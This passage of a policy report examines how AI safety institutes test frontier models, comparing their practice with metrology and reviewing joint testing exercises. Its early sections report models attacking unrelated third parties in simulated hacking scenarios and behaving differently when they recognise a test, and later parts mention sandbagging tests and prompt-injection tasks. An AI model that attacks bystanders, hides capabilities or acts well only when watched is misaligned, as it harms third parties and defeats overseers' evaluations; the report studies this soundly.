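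Testers can reduce that danger by allowing only approved sites, cutting off the internet, or simulating everything the agent can reach. Each step removes something a real attacker would have and may give the agent another clue that it is in a test. How much this matters depends on what the testers want to learn. A simulated victim is enough to test whether a model would attack an innocent third party, provided the model finds the victim convincing, because testers need only see the model try. They need real software to test whether the attack would work, because a simulator that writes a plausible reply can't show whether the code would have run. They can run that software on an isolated network to avoid putting anyone at risk.

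UK AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model working on a hacking challenge has an opportunity to attack an unrelated third party through software that party relies on. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, with their cyber classifiers off. A simulator responded to the models' commands, so their actions could not affect real people. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra attacked at a higher rate in simulations of this kind than earlier OpenAI models did.

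OpenAI had found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI's evaluations covered a wider range of behaviour, and a model can break fewer rules overall but break one particular rule more often. Astra's recognition that it was being tested could also explain part of the difference, since it had noticed the simulation too often for UK AISI to trust its results in the recreated incident.

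Testers can't correct for test recognition by simply raising or lowering the attack rate, because recognition seems to push the rate in either direction. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested tends to behave well, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in their experiments. But a model may attack more freely if it decides its victims are imaginary. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated.

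The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence for improved training, because adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. If the models behaved better because they recognised the evaluation, part of the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory. An institute could help to separate the two explanations by reporting one attack rate for runs in which the model mentioned a test and another for runs in which it did not, though the comparison would be less clear if some models recognised a test without saying so.

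Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. In July, Mythos 5 made a similar claim about people who did exist, and some models claim to be in a simulation during ordinary use. The advice is sound for deciding whether a model has a problem, but less useful for estimating how often the problem would occur, because a model that correctly identifies a simulation may be more careful elsewhere. UK AISI's result for Astra is therefore good evidence that the model will sometimes attack people outside its task, but weak evidence of how often it would do so in the real world.

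## What metrology and standards bodies do to make measurements comparable

Getting laboratories in different countries to agree on a measurement is a much older problem than models that behave differently because they recognise a test. In 1875 seventeen countries signed the Metre Convention, which created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. Governments have since built a system in which a factory in Mexico can rely on a calibration certificate from Germany without repeating the calibration. AI safety institutes already have a few parts of this system and could copy several more, although some parts work only if the object under test stays the same.

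### A quantity, a reference and an uncertainty

Metrologists first define what they are measuring. They define the length of a steel bar at a specific temperature, usually 20 °C, because steel expands as it warms. A model's score depends on many more conditions, such as the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts, so its definition needs to include them too.

They then link the measurement to a reference. A result is *traceable* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to the reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. For example, an inspector might check a shop's scales with weights that a calibration laboratory has compared with more accurate ones, and so on up to the national metrology institute. According to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023), a national institute normally either produces the unit itself by an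 approved method or has its standards calibrated by another institute with a recognised capability.

Finally, they state how wrong the result could be. Laboratories usually report an *expanded uncertainty*, written U, which is a margin of roughly twice the standard error on either side of the result. This range should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The margin has to cover every important source of error, including the instrument, the reference and the variation between repeats. The laboratory lists these sources in an "uncertainty budget", which a national institute must make available in full when it asks other countries to recognise a capability. AI institutes could write such a budget today, with entries for the choice of tasks, the scaffold, the token limit and the grader. The resulting margin would often be much wider than the ones they publish now.

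### Comparisons between national laboratories

A careful laboratory can still overlook a source of error, and repeating its own measurement won't reveal it. National institutes therefore measure the same thing and compare results. Under *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), institutes accept each other's certificates largely on the basis of *key comparisons*, which expert committees choose to test the main techniques in each field. The organisers calculate a reference value, then publish how far each institute's result was from it and the uncertainty of that difference.

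An institute that wants recognition for a measurement service declares the quantity it measures, the range it covers and the uncertainty of its results. Experts from its own region review the claim, and then experts from other regions do. Only one institute per country can hold national responsibility for a given capability. The United States has no such rule for AI, and both CAISI and the National Security Agency have a role in testing models' hacking skills. In November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* counted 262 participants, 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 recognised capabilities.

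The kilogram shows why comparisons are useful. Since 2019 its definition has depended on a constant of nature instead of a metal cylinder, so any laboratory with the right equipment can produce one. BIPM's *Annual Review 2025* describes the third comparison since that change, which involved ten institutes. Six used a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, one used a related electrical method, and three in effect counted the atoms in a silicon sphere. Their uncertainties ranged from 12 to 57 micrograms (billionths of a kilogram).

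The two institutes with the smallest uncertainties had disagreed in earlier results, so at least one of them probably had an error it did not know about. If each had claimed an uncertainty of 500 micrograms, nobody would have noticed the disagreement. The two agreed this time, but metrologists still use a "consensus value" instead of any single laboratory's kilogram, and will do so until the independent methods agree well enough. The latest consensus value took effect on 1 March 2026.

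The agreement was also more convincing because the methods differed. Two AI institutes that run the same tasks with the same software could agree because they share an error, as could two laboratories that use the same model of balance.

### Two formulas

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates variation within a laboratory from variation between laboratories:

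s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, the typical spread when one laboratory repeats a test. The spread between laboratories is s_L, and the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, combines s_r and s_L. For someone reading a single result from one laboratory, the relevant spread is s_R, even if the laboratory reports only s_r.

Suppose eight institutes each test the same model several times. Scores within each institute vary with a standard deviation, s_r, of 3 points, and the institutes differ from one another with a standard deviation, s_L, of 6 points. The combined standard deviation, s_R, is then √(36 + 9), or 6.7 points. By the standard's rule of thumb, two results should differ by more than 2.8 standard deviations only about one time in twenty. That limit is 8 points for two runs at one institute and 19 points for one run at each of two institutes. If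 every institute averaged ten runs, the second limit would fall only to 17 points, because repeating a test does not reduce s_L.

An institute cannot estimate the between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L, alone. Organisers of experiments to estimate it commonly recruit eight to fifteen laboratories. The Network has ten members, some with few staff, so even if all of them took part, they would get only a rough estimate.

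To check whether two particular results agree, laboratories calculate

E_n = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. If E_n lies between −1 and 1, the results count as agreeing. Suppose one institute gives a model a score of 62% and another gives it 50%. With an uncertainty of 6 points each, E_n is 12/8.5, or 1.41, and they disagree. With 13.6 points each, E_n is 12/19.2, or 0.62, and they agree, although neither score has changed.

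Both uncertainties are realistic. With the invented variances used earlier for a model that scores 60%, a test of 50 tasks with one run each has an expanded uncertainty of 13.6 points, and reducing that to 6 points would take about 256 tasks. If two institutes each had an uncertainty of 13.6 points, their scores would count as agreeing unless they were more than 19 points apart. Anyone who announces that two institutes agree should also give the smallest difference that the comparison could have detected.

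The formula assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If both institutes used the same 50 tasks, luck in the choice of tasks would affect both scores and could not explain the gap between them. Each score's uncertainty would then include only the variation between runs, which is 7.8 points, and E_n would be 1.08. So the scores of 62% and 50% agree if the institutes used different tasks, but narrowly disagree if they used the same ones.

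### Competence, proficiency tests and accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers a laboratory's everyday work, whereas a comparison checks it on one occasion. The standard requires competent staff, impartiality, validated methods and records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work. BIPM requires the national institutes in the Arrangement to meet it for their calibration and measurement services, and to have their quality systems fully reviewed at least every five years. The standard also requires a laboratory to verify that its equipment meets the specification before using it. This check might have caught the misconfigured router in UK AISI's Zero Energy test.

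Most laboratories never take part in a key comparison but join *proficiency tests* instead. An organiser might send samples of the same water to fifty laboratories, ask each to measure the lead in it, and compare their answers with a value it has kept secret. ISO/IEC 17043 requires the organiser to make sure the samples are alike and stable, and to guard against laboratories sharing answers. The organiser can score each laboratory with E_n, using the secret value as x₂.

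AI institutes could do something similar with a model that has a hidden skill. The organiser would train an open-weight model to show the skill only when given a password, measure the skill with the password, and then ask several institutes to estimate it without the password. Testers did badly in a related exercise, UK AISI's 2025 test on deliberate underperformance. That is a good reason to hold more of these exercises, since an institute that can't find a deliberately planted skill may also miss one that arose unintentionally.

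In *accreditation*, a separate body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and confirms that it is competent to perform particular tests. The accreditation body does not sell those tests, and other countries' accreditation bodies review its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal for private AI testing firms would use this system.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have accreditation for its model tests. Accreditation would be awkward for an institute that changes its methods every few months, although accreditation bodies can grant a "flexible scope" that lets a laboratory adapt its methods within limits. As a smaller first step, an institute could ask metrologists from another country to review its procedures.

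### What AI testing has and lacks

Louise Wright of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's metrology institute, believes the principles of metrology also apply to AI. In BIPM's *Keynote presentations from FORUM-MD 2026* (2026), she calls for traceable test data, tests that address clearly defined risks, and a proper evaluation of uncertainty. AI institutes can already test for clearly defined risks and evaluate uncertainty, but making test data traceable is harder.

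| Part of the system | Measuring mass | Testing a model's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | The kilogram, fixed by a constant of nature | A score on particular tasks, with no common unit |
| Reference | National standards compared with one another | None, though open-weight models could serve |
| Uncertainty | A reviewed budget of all important sources | Often only the variation between runs or tasks |
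| Comparisons | Regular, with published deviations | A few joint exercises |
| Competence rules | ISO/IEC 17025 | Voluntary guidance on good practice |
| Outside check | Peer reviewers, often with accreditation bodies | None required |

The most basic problem is the lack of a unit. A model that scores 60% on one test may score 20% on another, and there is no way to convert between the two scores. UK AISI's time horizon looks more like a unit because it is in hours, and it is easier to interpret than a percentage. But another laboratory could not reproduce it from the definition alone, because it depends on whose working time the institute used as a yardstick and rises with the token limit.

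AI testing also has no reference model. A fixed set of open-weight models could serve a similar purpose to the metal cylinder near Paris whose mass defined the kilogram for 130 years. If an institute measured a reference model's score at 10 points below everyone else's result, it would know to look for a fault in its setup before testing anything new. However, open models trail the best closed ones, so the institute would be checking its methods on a weaker model than the one it was about to assess. Metrologists face the same difficulty. A laboratory that is accurate at one kilogram may not be accurate at one tonne, so they state the range over which its measurement capability holds.

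Tasks also go out of date, as Zero Energy did on its first use. Metrologists replace references too, but they link the new ones to the old. In January 2025, air-monitoring networks began adopting a new value for how strongly ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which they use to calculate ozone levels. BIPM provided guidance on recalibrating instruments and recording the change alongside the data. AI institutes could make a similar link by running an old test and its replacement on the same models, as UK AISI did with two cyber ranges in July 2026.

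The model under test also changes with each release, and sometimes between releases. Objects sent between metrology laboratories can drift too, so the organiser often measures them at the start and end of a comparison. Institutes that share a closed model could likewise run a small fixed set of tasks at the start and end to check whether the developer had changed it. This would make their comparison fairer, but readers may still learn little from an audit about the model's replacement, whereas a calibrated weight can stay useful for years.

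### Quantities defined by a procedure

The lack of a unit may matter less than it seems, because metrology also handles quantities that exist only through a procedure, such as hardness. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into metal with a small force, increases the force, returns to the small force and measures how much deeper the cone now sits. The hardness is 100 minus this depth in units of 0.002 mm, so a depth of 0.08 mm gives 60. Hardness has no natural unit, but laboratories get about the same answer because a standard fixes the shape of the cone, the forces and the timing, and they can check their machines on reference blocks of known hardness.

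A score of 60% on named tasks, with a named scaffold and 50 million tokens, could be a quantity of the same kind. The CIPM's system allows for this to some extent, because an institute that cannot trace a measurement to the international system of units can propose another recognised standard through the expert committee for its field. Minutes of a March 2026 meeting, published by BIPM, describe a draft of the next international vocabulary of metrology. Its new entries concern "nominal properties", which are classifications without a size, such as blood groups. A grader's verdict that a model's reply is a refusal would be another example.

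The hardness analogy is a good reason to think that AI scores can be proper measurements, but it does not show that they are useful. Engineers know from long experience how hardness relates to wear and strength, but nobody has comparable evidence of how practice break-ins relate to real attacks. Developers can also train a model on published tasks.

### NIST's tests on withheld data

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, largely on photographs that developers cannot obtain. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs every product on its own computers with the same images. This prevents developers from tuning their software to those photographs or changing it during the test.

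NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform, launched in July 2026, applies this approach to a wider range of models. Under the road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute a private dataset with a task, and model providers submit models. NIST acts as a neutral third party, scores all the models in the same way, and intends to publish each result with its uncertainty. AITE began with three tasks and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas over four phases, none of which has a fixed date.

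The first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE does not yet test dangerous capabilities. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and add that the agency's reports are not endorsements. These limits are sensible for a small set of tests, but an institute that audits a model for danger has to draw some conclusions about situations it did not test.

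Withholding the test data makes cheating harder, but it also makes results harder to reproduce, because no other laboratory has the questions. NIST could share some of them with trusted institutes abroad, at the risk of a leak. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer could also record the questions during the test. Face recognition companies avoid this problem by giving NIST their software, but frontier AI developers may be unwilling to share their models' weights.

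ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft from NIST that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital would probably learn more from a test designed around its own work, but it could not compare its score with that of a hospital that had designed a different test.

### Links between metrology bodies and AI institutes

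The United States has the closest link between an AI safety institute and a metrology body, since CAISI is part of NIST. But a March presentation by NIST (2026) shows the centre and the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs AITE, as separate AI programmes. Officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, despite its place in NIST. About six weeks later, NIST launched AITE with a promise of public results. The first AITE tasks are harmless, which may be why the two policies could coexist.

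The centre also has aims that a metrology institute would not normally have. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre will advocate for American interests in the Network and for "gold-standard measurement science". In the kilogram comparison, NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology followed the same protocol and accepted the same rules for calculating the result. The Network has no Chinese member. A comparison of AI tests with China would be difficult to arrange, because a model's ability to attack computers is far more sensitive information than the mass of a metal cylinder. But agreement between laboratories in rival countries would be easier to believe than agreement among allies.

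France has a looser arrangement, in which the national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, is a member of the French AI institute, INESIA. LNE took part in the kilogram comparison with its own Kibble balance, so INESIA can draw on people with experience in making their measurements agree with those of foreign laboratories. Whether these people influence its AI tests depends on how closely the members work together.

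Britain keeps its measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), separate from UK AISI. *An introduction to NPL* (Bhandari, 2024) reports that the laboratory has more than 1,300 staff and is owned by the science ministry, to which UK AISI also belonged until July 2026. NPL now has a Centre for AI Measurement, which is part of an £11 million fund, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. That fund is less than a tenth of the additional £120 million that the Treasury promised UK AISI. According to Metrology News, the centre's services include training, consultancy and test facilities, with particular benefits for small companies. The centre therefore seems to serve businesses that want to show their products work, whereas UK AISI concentrates on the strongest models.

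The AI Standards Hub, which NPL helped to found, argues that metrology institutes are well placed to test AI because they do not compete with companies and already belong to international networks. The hub has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable. Metrologists are less likely, however, to know how to get the best performance from a model or break its safeguards. UK AISI has also produced several of the statistical methods described earlier without being part of a metrology institute. Britain could get most of the benefit by asking NPL to help UK AISI with uncertainty budgets and comparisons, without merging the two.

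Metrology institutes have also begun to work on AI together. BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI (FORUM-MD-TG-AI)* sets out plans for a shared vocabulary, guidance on traceability and uncertainty, and contact with AI safety bodies. An earlier BIPM membership list shows NPL as chair and includes both NIST and the Chinese institute, so the group might be able to discuss methods with people whom the Network does not reach. By March 2026 the group had drafted a white paper on AI regulation around the world. This is useful preparation, but the group is not yet close to comparing AI tests.

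### Why metrology institutes rarely regulate

Metrology institutes usually measure things and leave enforcement to others. BIPM and OIML's *Metrology* (2026) says that national institutes develop and validate measurement techniques, while separate legal metrology authorities enforce the rules for regulated measurements, such as the amount of fuel a pump delivers. The CIPM's Arrangement also separates measurement from enforcement. It is not a treaty, creates no binding legal obligations, and does not necessarily extend to a country's regulators. Each institute remains solely responsible for its own results.

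A laboratory that also sets a legal limit has an interest in which side of the limit a result falls on. Separating measurement from regulation also lets countries with different laws share measurements. For example, two governments can agree on how much ozone is in the air while setting different limits on it.

UK AISI and CAISI, like metrology institutes, have no power to punish anyone. In metrology, separate authorities handle enforcement, and a fuel pump inspector can test a pump without the garage's consent. Britain and the United States have no equivalent authority that can require access to a closed model for testing and act on the result. South Korea has a version of this arrangement, in which an institute tests and a ministry enforces. The EU's AI Office can do both, so it will have to show that its wish to win a case doesn't influence its measurements. Appointing independent experts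 to run the tests, which the AI Act allows, would help.

### The pace of standards

Metrologists and standards committees work by consensus. A definition that best practice depends on may take years to settle, and sometimes the experts fail to settle it. According to BIPM minutes, considerable discussion produced no wide agreement on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, so the draft vocabulary kept the old one. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the system's highest authority, meets every four to six years, so an institute that needs a test procedure this winter can't wait for the next meeting. At its October 2026 meeting, the conference adopted a resolution on digital metrology, listed in BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026). An earlier draft encouraged work on metrology for AI.

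ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which jointly write AI standards, are also slow to revise them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that they typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. AI models, by contrast, took about a year to go from solving none of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them. The paper also points out that most of these standards are behind a paywall, whereas UK AISI gives its testing software away.

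The Network has moved faster. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, published their points of agreement in February 2026 and issued their guide to good practice in July. A small group of friendly governments can move quickly partly because it leaves out countries that might object. The 2024 paper rates standards from such a group high for responsiveness and low for legitimacy, and gives the global ISO/IEC committee the opposite ratings.

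Institutes could revise tasks, scaffolds and token budgets among themselves as models improve, and use international standards for things that change slowly, such as how to state an uncertainty or organise a comparison. They would not need to wait for new standards, because ISO 5725 and ISO/IEC 17025 already apply to many kinds of test.

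## Whether different institutes get the same result

Institutes have seldom run the same test on the same model and published both results. When they have, some scores differed by 6 to 23 percentage points, and the causes that they could identify were differences in settings, prompts and software. The Network's members held three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, and Singapore and South Korea held a smaller one in 2026. The British and American institutes have also audited models together, but they apparently divided the work.

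### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a trial of the process. The institutes therefore accepted two benchmarks that were probably saturated: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Only the American institute ran a third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages.

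| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the US used the same eight. Singapore's score was still 6.5 points below the US score. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

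Even then, the British and American results did not quite agree by the E_n test from metrology, which divides the gap between two results by their combined uncertainty and counts anything above 1 as a disagreement. E_n is 1.02 if the published margins are standard errors and 2.05 if they are already expanded uncertainties. The gap of 1.6 points hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that the margins don't cover every source of uncertainty.

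The margins of error clearly did not account for differences in the prompt. On SQuAD2.0, the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, a gap many times larger than either margin. The institutes had varied the prompts on purpose, but anyone who saw only the British result would have had a very precise score and no warning that another competent team could get a much higher one.

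These are old results on easy questions. Agent tests have many more settings that can differ between institutes, so institutes would probably agree less on them today than they did in the pilot.

### Ten languages, mostly one laboratory

The next exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the EU also took part, but the US did not. The participants finished the tests in February 2025 and published the full report that June.

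*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the other institutes judged the replies in languages their staff spoke. Japan and Australia also reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems with the same settings. These reruns could have shown how reproducible the results were, but the paper does not compare their scores with Singapore's. The published rates come from a single run per language.

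The exercise is more informative about graders. An autograder disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In one set of 400 Japanese replies, people found 81 unacceptable. The autograder passed 40 of those and never failed a reply that people accepted. It rated 90% of the replies acceptable, while people rated 80% acceptable, so two institutes grading the same replies could report scores ten points apart if one used the autograder and the other used people. The true disagreement may be larger, because the Japanese annotators could see the autograder's verdicts and the model's name while grading.

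Translation changed some of the questions. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, which made the request sound less harmful. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a request to evade copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems was not malicious in Canada, where that copyright has expired. When a model gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection, the French annotator judged the answer detailed enough to act on, but the English annotator did not.

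Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. This is reassuring about the human graders, but a model may have answered differently because a translator had changed the question.

### Agents, with the work divided

The Network published its third exercise in July 2025, again without US participation. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands.

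In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore again ran the main tests, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others made an innocent request, but a file contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Because of what they had learned from the previous exercise, the institutes kept the autograders' verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet. Depending on the language, one autograder disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Those rates are higher than in the exercise on chatbot replies, although the models and tasks also differed. Some autograders passed an agent that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, whereas people counted this as partial compliance.

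Even adding up the grades caused a small discrepancy between the Canadian and French institutes. Both compare their results with English, Canada in its chapter on Farsi and France in its chapter on French. For the same model, Canada reports an English pass rate of 57% and France reports 60%, perhaps because they treated unscorable replies differently.

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute ran the cybersecurity strand. They gave two open-weight models 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All three started with the same tools and a baseline of ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. Seah and colleagues break the scores down by model and benchmark but not by institute, so the results show how the settings affect scores but not whether the three institutes agreed.

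| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness) raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Intercode score fell by about 39% | Little effect |
| Prompt asks for explicit reasoning | 67.5% to 62.0% on Intercode | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Prompt adds a worked example | 67.5% to 62.8% on Intercode | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no gain | Almost no gain |

In a hierarchical model of all the results, neither the prompts nor removing a single tool had a significant effect. Temperature had a significant effect only on Model E, though the published report's closing recommendations name the wrong model. The token result applies to these two models and can't be assumed to hold for newer ones, which UK AISI later found could use far larger token budgets.

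Faults in the tests may have mattered as much as the settings. A keyword search found signs of a broken environment, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task named a file that did not exist, which caused four failures in ten attempts. If three institutes run the same faulty task, they will all get the same low score, so their agreement would not be evidence that the score was right.

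### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) provides the best evidence on reproducibility. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes each built their own version of 12 office tasks. In one task, an agent has to invite people from another company to a meeting and summarise the previous meeting, without revealing that its own side is thinking of suing them.

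The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the three agent models, the marking criteria and ten runs per scenario for each model. They wrote their software separately. Singapore used its own system and let the agent talk directly to a simulated user, while South Korea used Inspect, the British testing software, and made the user a tool the agent could consult. South Korea also connected agents to some live services that Singapore simulated.

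The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Scenarios designed by | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result | Singapore's result if unfinished runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 58.3% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
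| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.7% |

Five of the six pairs are within five points of each other. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows that part of the remaining difference arose because Singapore left out 17 runs of the South Korean scenarios that had reached its step limit. If those runs count as failures, all three gaps on those scenarios are under two points.

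The results agreed more closely than the pilot might have suggested, but the comparison was not very sensitive. With about 60 runs on each side, and assuming the runs were independent, two results near 20% would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points before E_n exceeded 1.

The sixth pair does disagree. Model B's results on the Singaporean scenarios are 23 points apart, with an E_n of about 1.3. The model was fully safe, meaning it leaked nothing, in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of South Korea's, so the gap is in how often it completed the task correctly. A difference in the tools or the simulated user could explain that, but the two versions differed in several ways at once, so Baek and colleagues cannot identify the cause. They conclude that the variation shows how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software.

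The ranking of models also differed between institutes. On the South Korean scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's runs (93.5%), but Model A met the most in South Korea's (90.2%, against 84.5% for Model B). A ministry deciding which agent to buy could have received different advice depending on which institute ran the test.

Both institutes used the same language model as the grader and as the simulated user, so comparing their results could not reveal that model's systematic errors. People checked about a tenth of the transcripts, which gives some protection against those errors.

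### The British and American audits

In April 2024 the UK and the US agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them. According to UK AISI, they published two joint pre-release evaluations that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The two teams ran separate, complementary tests on Claude, and they seem to have done the same for o1. This is a sensible use of a short period of access, since two teams can cover more subjects than one. But it isn't replication, because a mistake in one team's test would not produce a conflict with the other team's score.

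The assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 looks similar. UK AISI and CAISI published one pooled set of results and did not state which institute ran which test. The Last Ones is a British test, while the ExploitBench charts are credited to CAISI. The overall estimate of hacking ability uses a method from earlier published reports, in which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Most likely, each institute contributed the test it knew best. If both institutes did run every test, readers cannot compare their scores.

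Separate results would have been particularly useful for The Last Ones. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the most capable models. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. Ten more attempts by the other institute, on its own machines, would have narrowed that range and also tested the British setup.

The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared. Once the weights are public, any institute can repeat the ExploitBench part of the assessment, as with CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek.

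### How the exercises compare with metrology

None of the AI exercises meets all the conditions of a metrology comparison, in which laboratories submit results blind, with stated uncertainties, and an organiser checks them against a reference value.

| Exercise | Same test run separately and compared? | Submitted blind? | Reference value? | Uncertainty stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Yes, on two benchmarks | No | No | By the UK and US |
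| Languages, 2025 | Rerun in two languages, but not compared | No | Human grades, for the autograder | No |
| Fraud and leaks, 2025 | No | Only the human grading | Human grades, for the autograders | No |
| Cybersecurity, 2025 | Results pooled | No | No | For pooled results |
| Singapore and South Korea, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Not with the main results |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | No sign of it | No | Scores of other models only | Yes |

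No institute failed, because no exercise set a limit beyond which a result would count as wrong. Singapore's first GSM8K score came closest. In a proficiency test it would have counted as an outlier, but here the technical teams met every week and Singapore corrected it. Singapore AISI deserves credit for publishing both scores. The corrected score shows what cooperation can achieve, but the first is a better guide to what an institute might publish when it works alone.

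Those figures give a rough estimate of the spread between laboratories. The standard deviation of the three GSM8K scores fell from 3.4 points before debugging to 0.9 after it. For SQuAD2.0, where each institute kept its own prompts, it was 4.7 points, more than ten times the stated margins. Three laboratories are too few for a reliable estimate, but these results give institutes no reason to ignore variation between laboratories.

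The organisers ran these exercises to learn how to test together, not as proficiency tests, and open discussion is the quickest way to find a parsing error. An organiser could get the benefits of both by collecting sealed results first and then opening the logs for discussion. This would add little work, and the 2024 pilot led to discussion of a similar idea, in which institutes would register their plans before testing.

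### Secret tasks, unequal access and cost

Comparisons between separate laboratories have used public benchmarks or harmless office tasks, not the tests behind the most alarming findings. If an institute sends its questions about nerve agents to nine partners, they could leak from nine more places. In July 2026 the Canadian institute argued for what it calls "selective disclosure". According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should state a test's aim and method openly but withhold dangerous chemical, biological and cyber datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. This is reasonable, but it lets another institute copy only the test's design, not the test itself. If the two scores then differ, nobody will know whether the difference came from the laboratories or the questions.

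Access to models is just as uneven. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the US that had received Claude Mythos Preview for testing. After the institute tested it, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada, among others. What these countries learn can improve their own tests, but it does not let anyone check the British result.

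Computing is probably less of an obstacle than staff time. By UK AISI's figures, ten more attempts at a hacking task would cost about $100. But three institutes needed weekly meetings to reconcile scores on school mathematics, and the institutes in the 2025 cybersecurity strand had time for only two alternative prompts. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. Evaluators who follow this advice will often give low priority to repeating someone else's test, because they expect to get the same result.

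### What institutes can share

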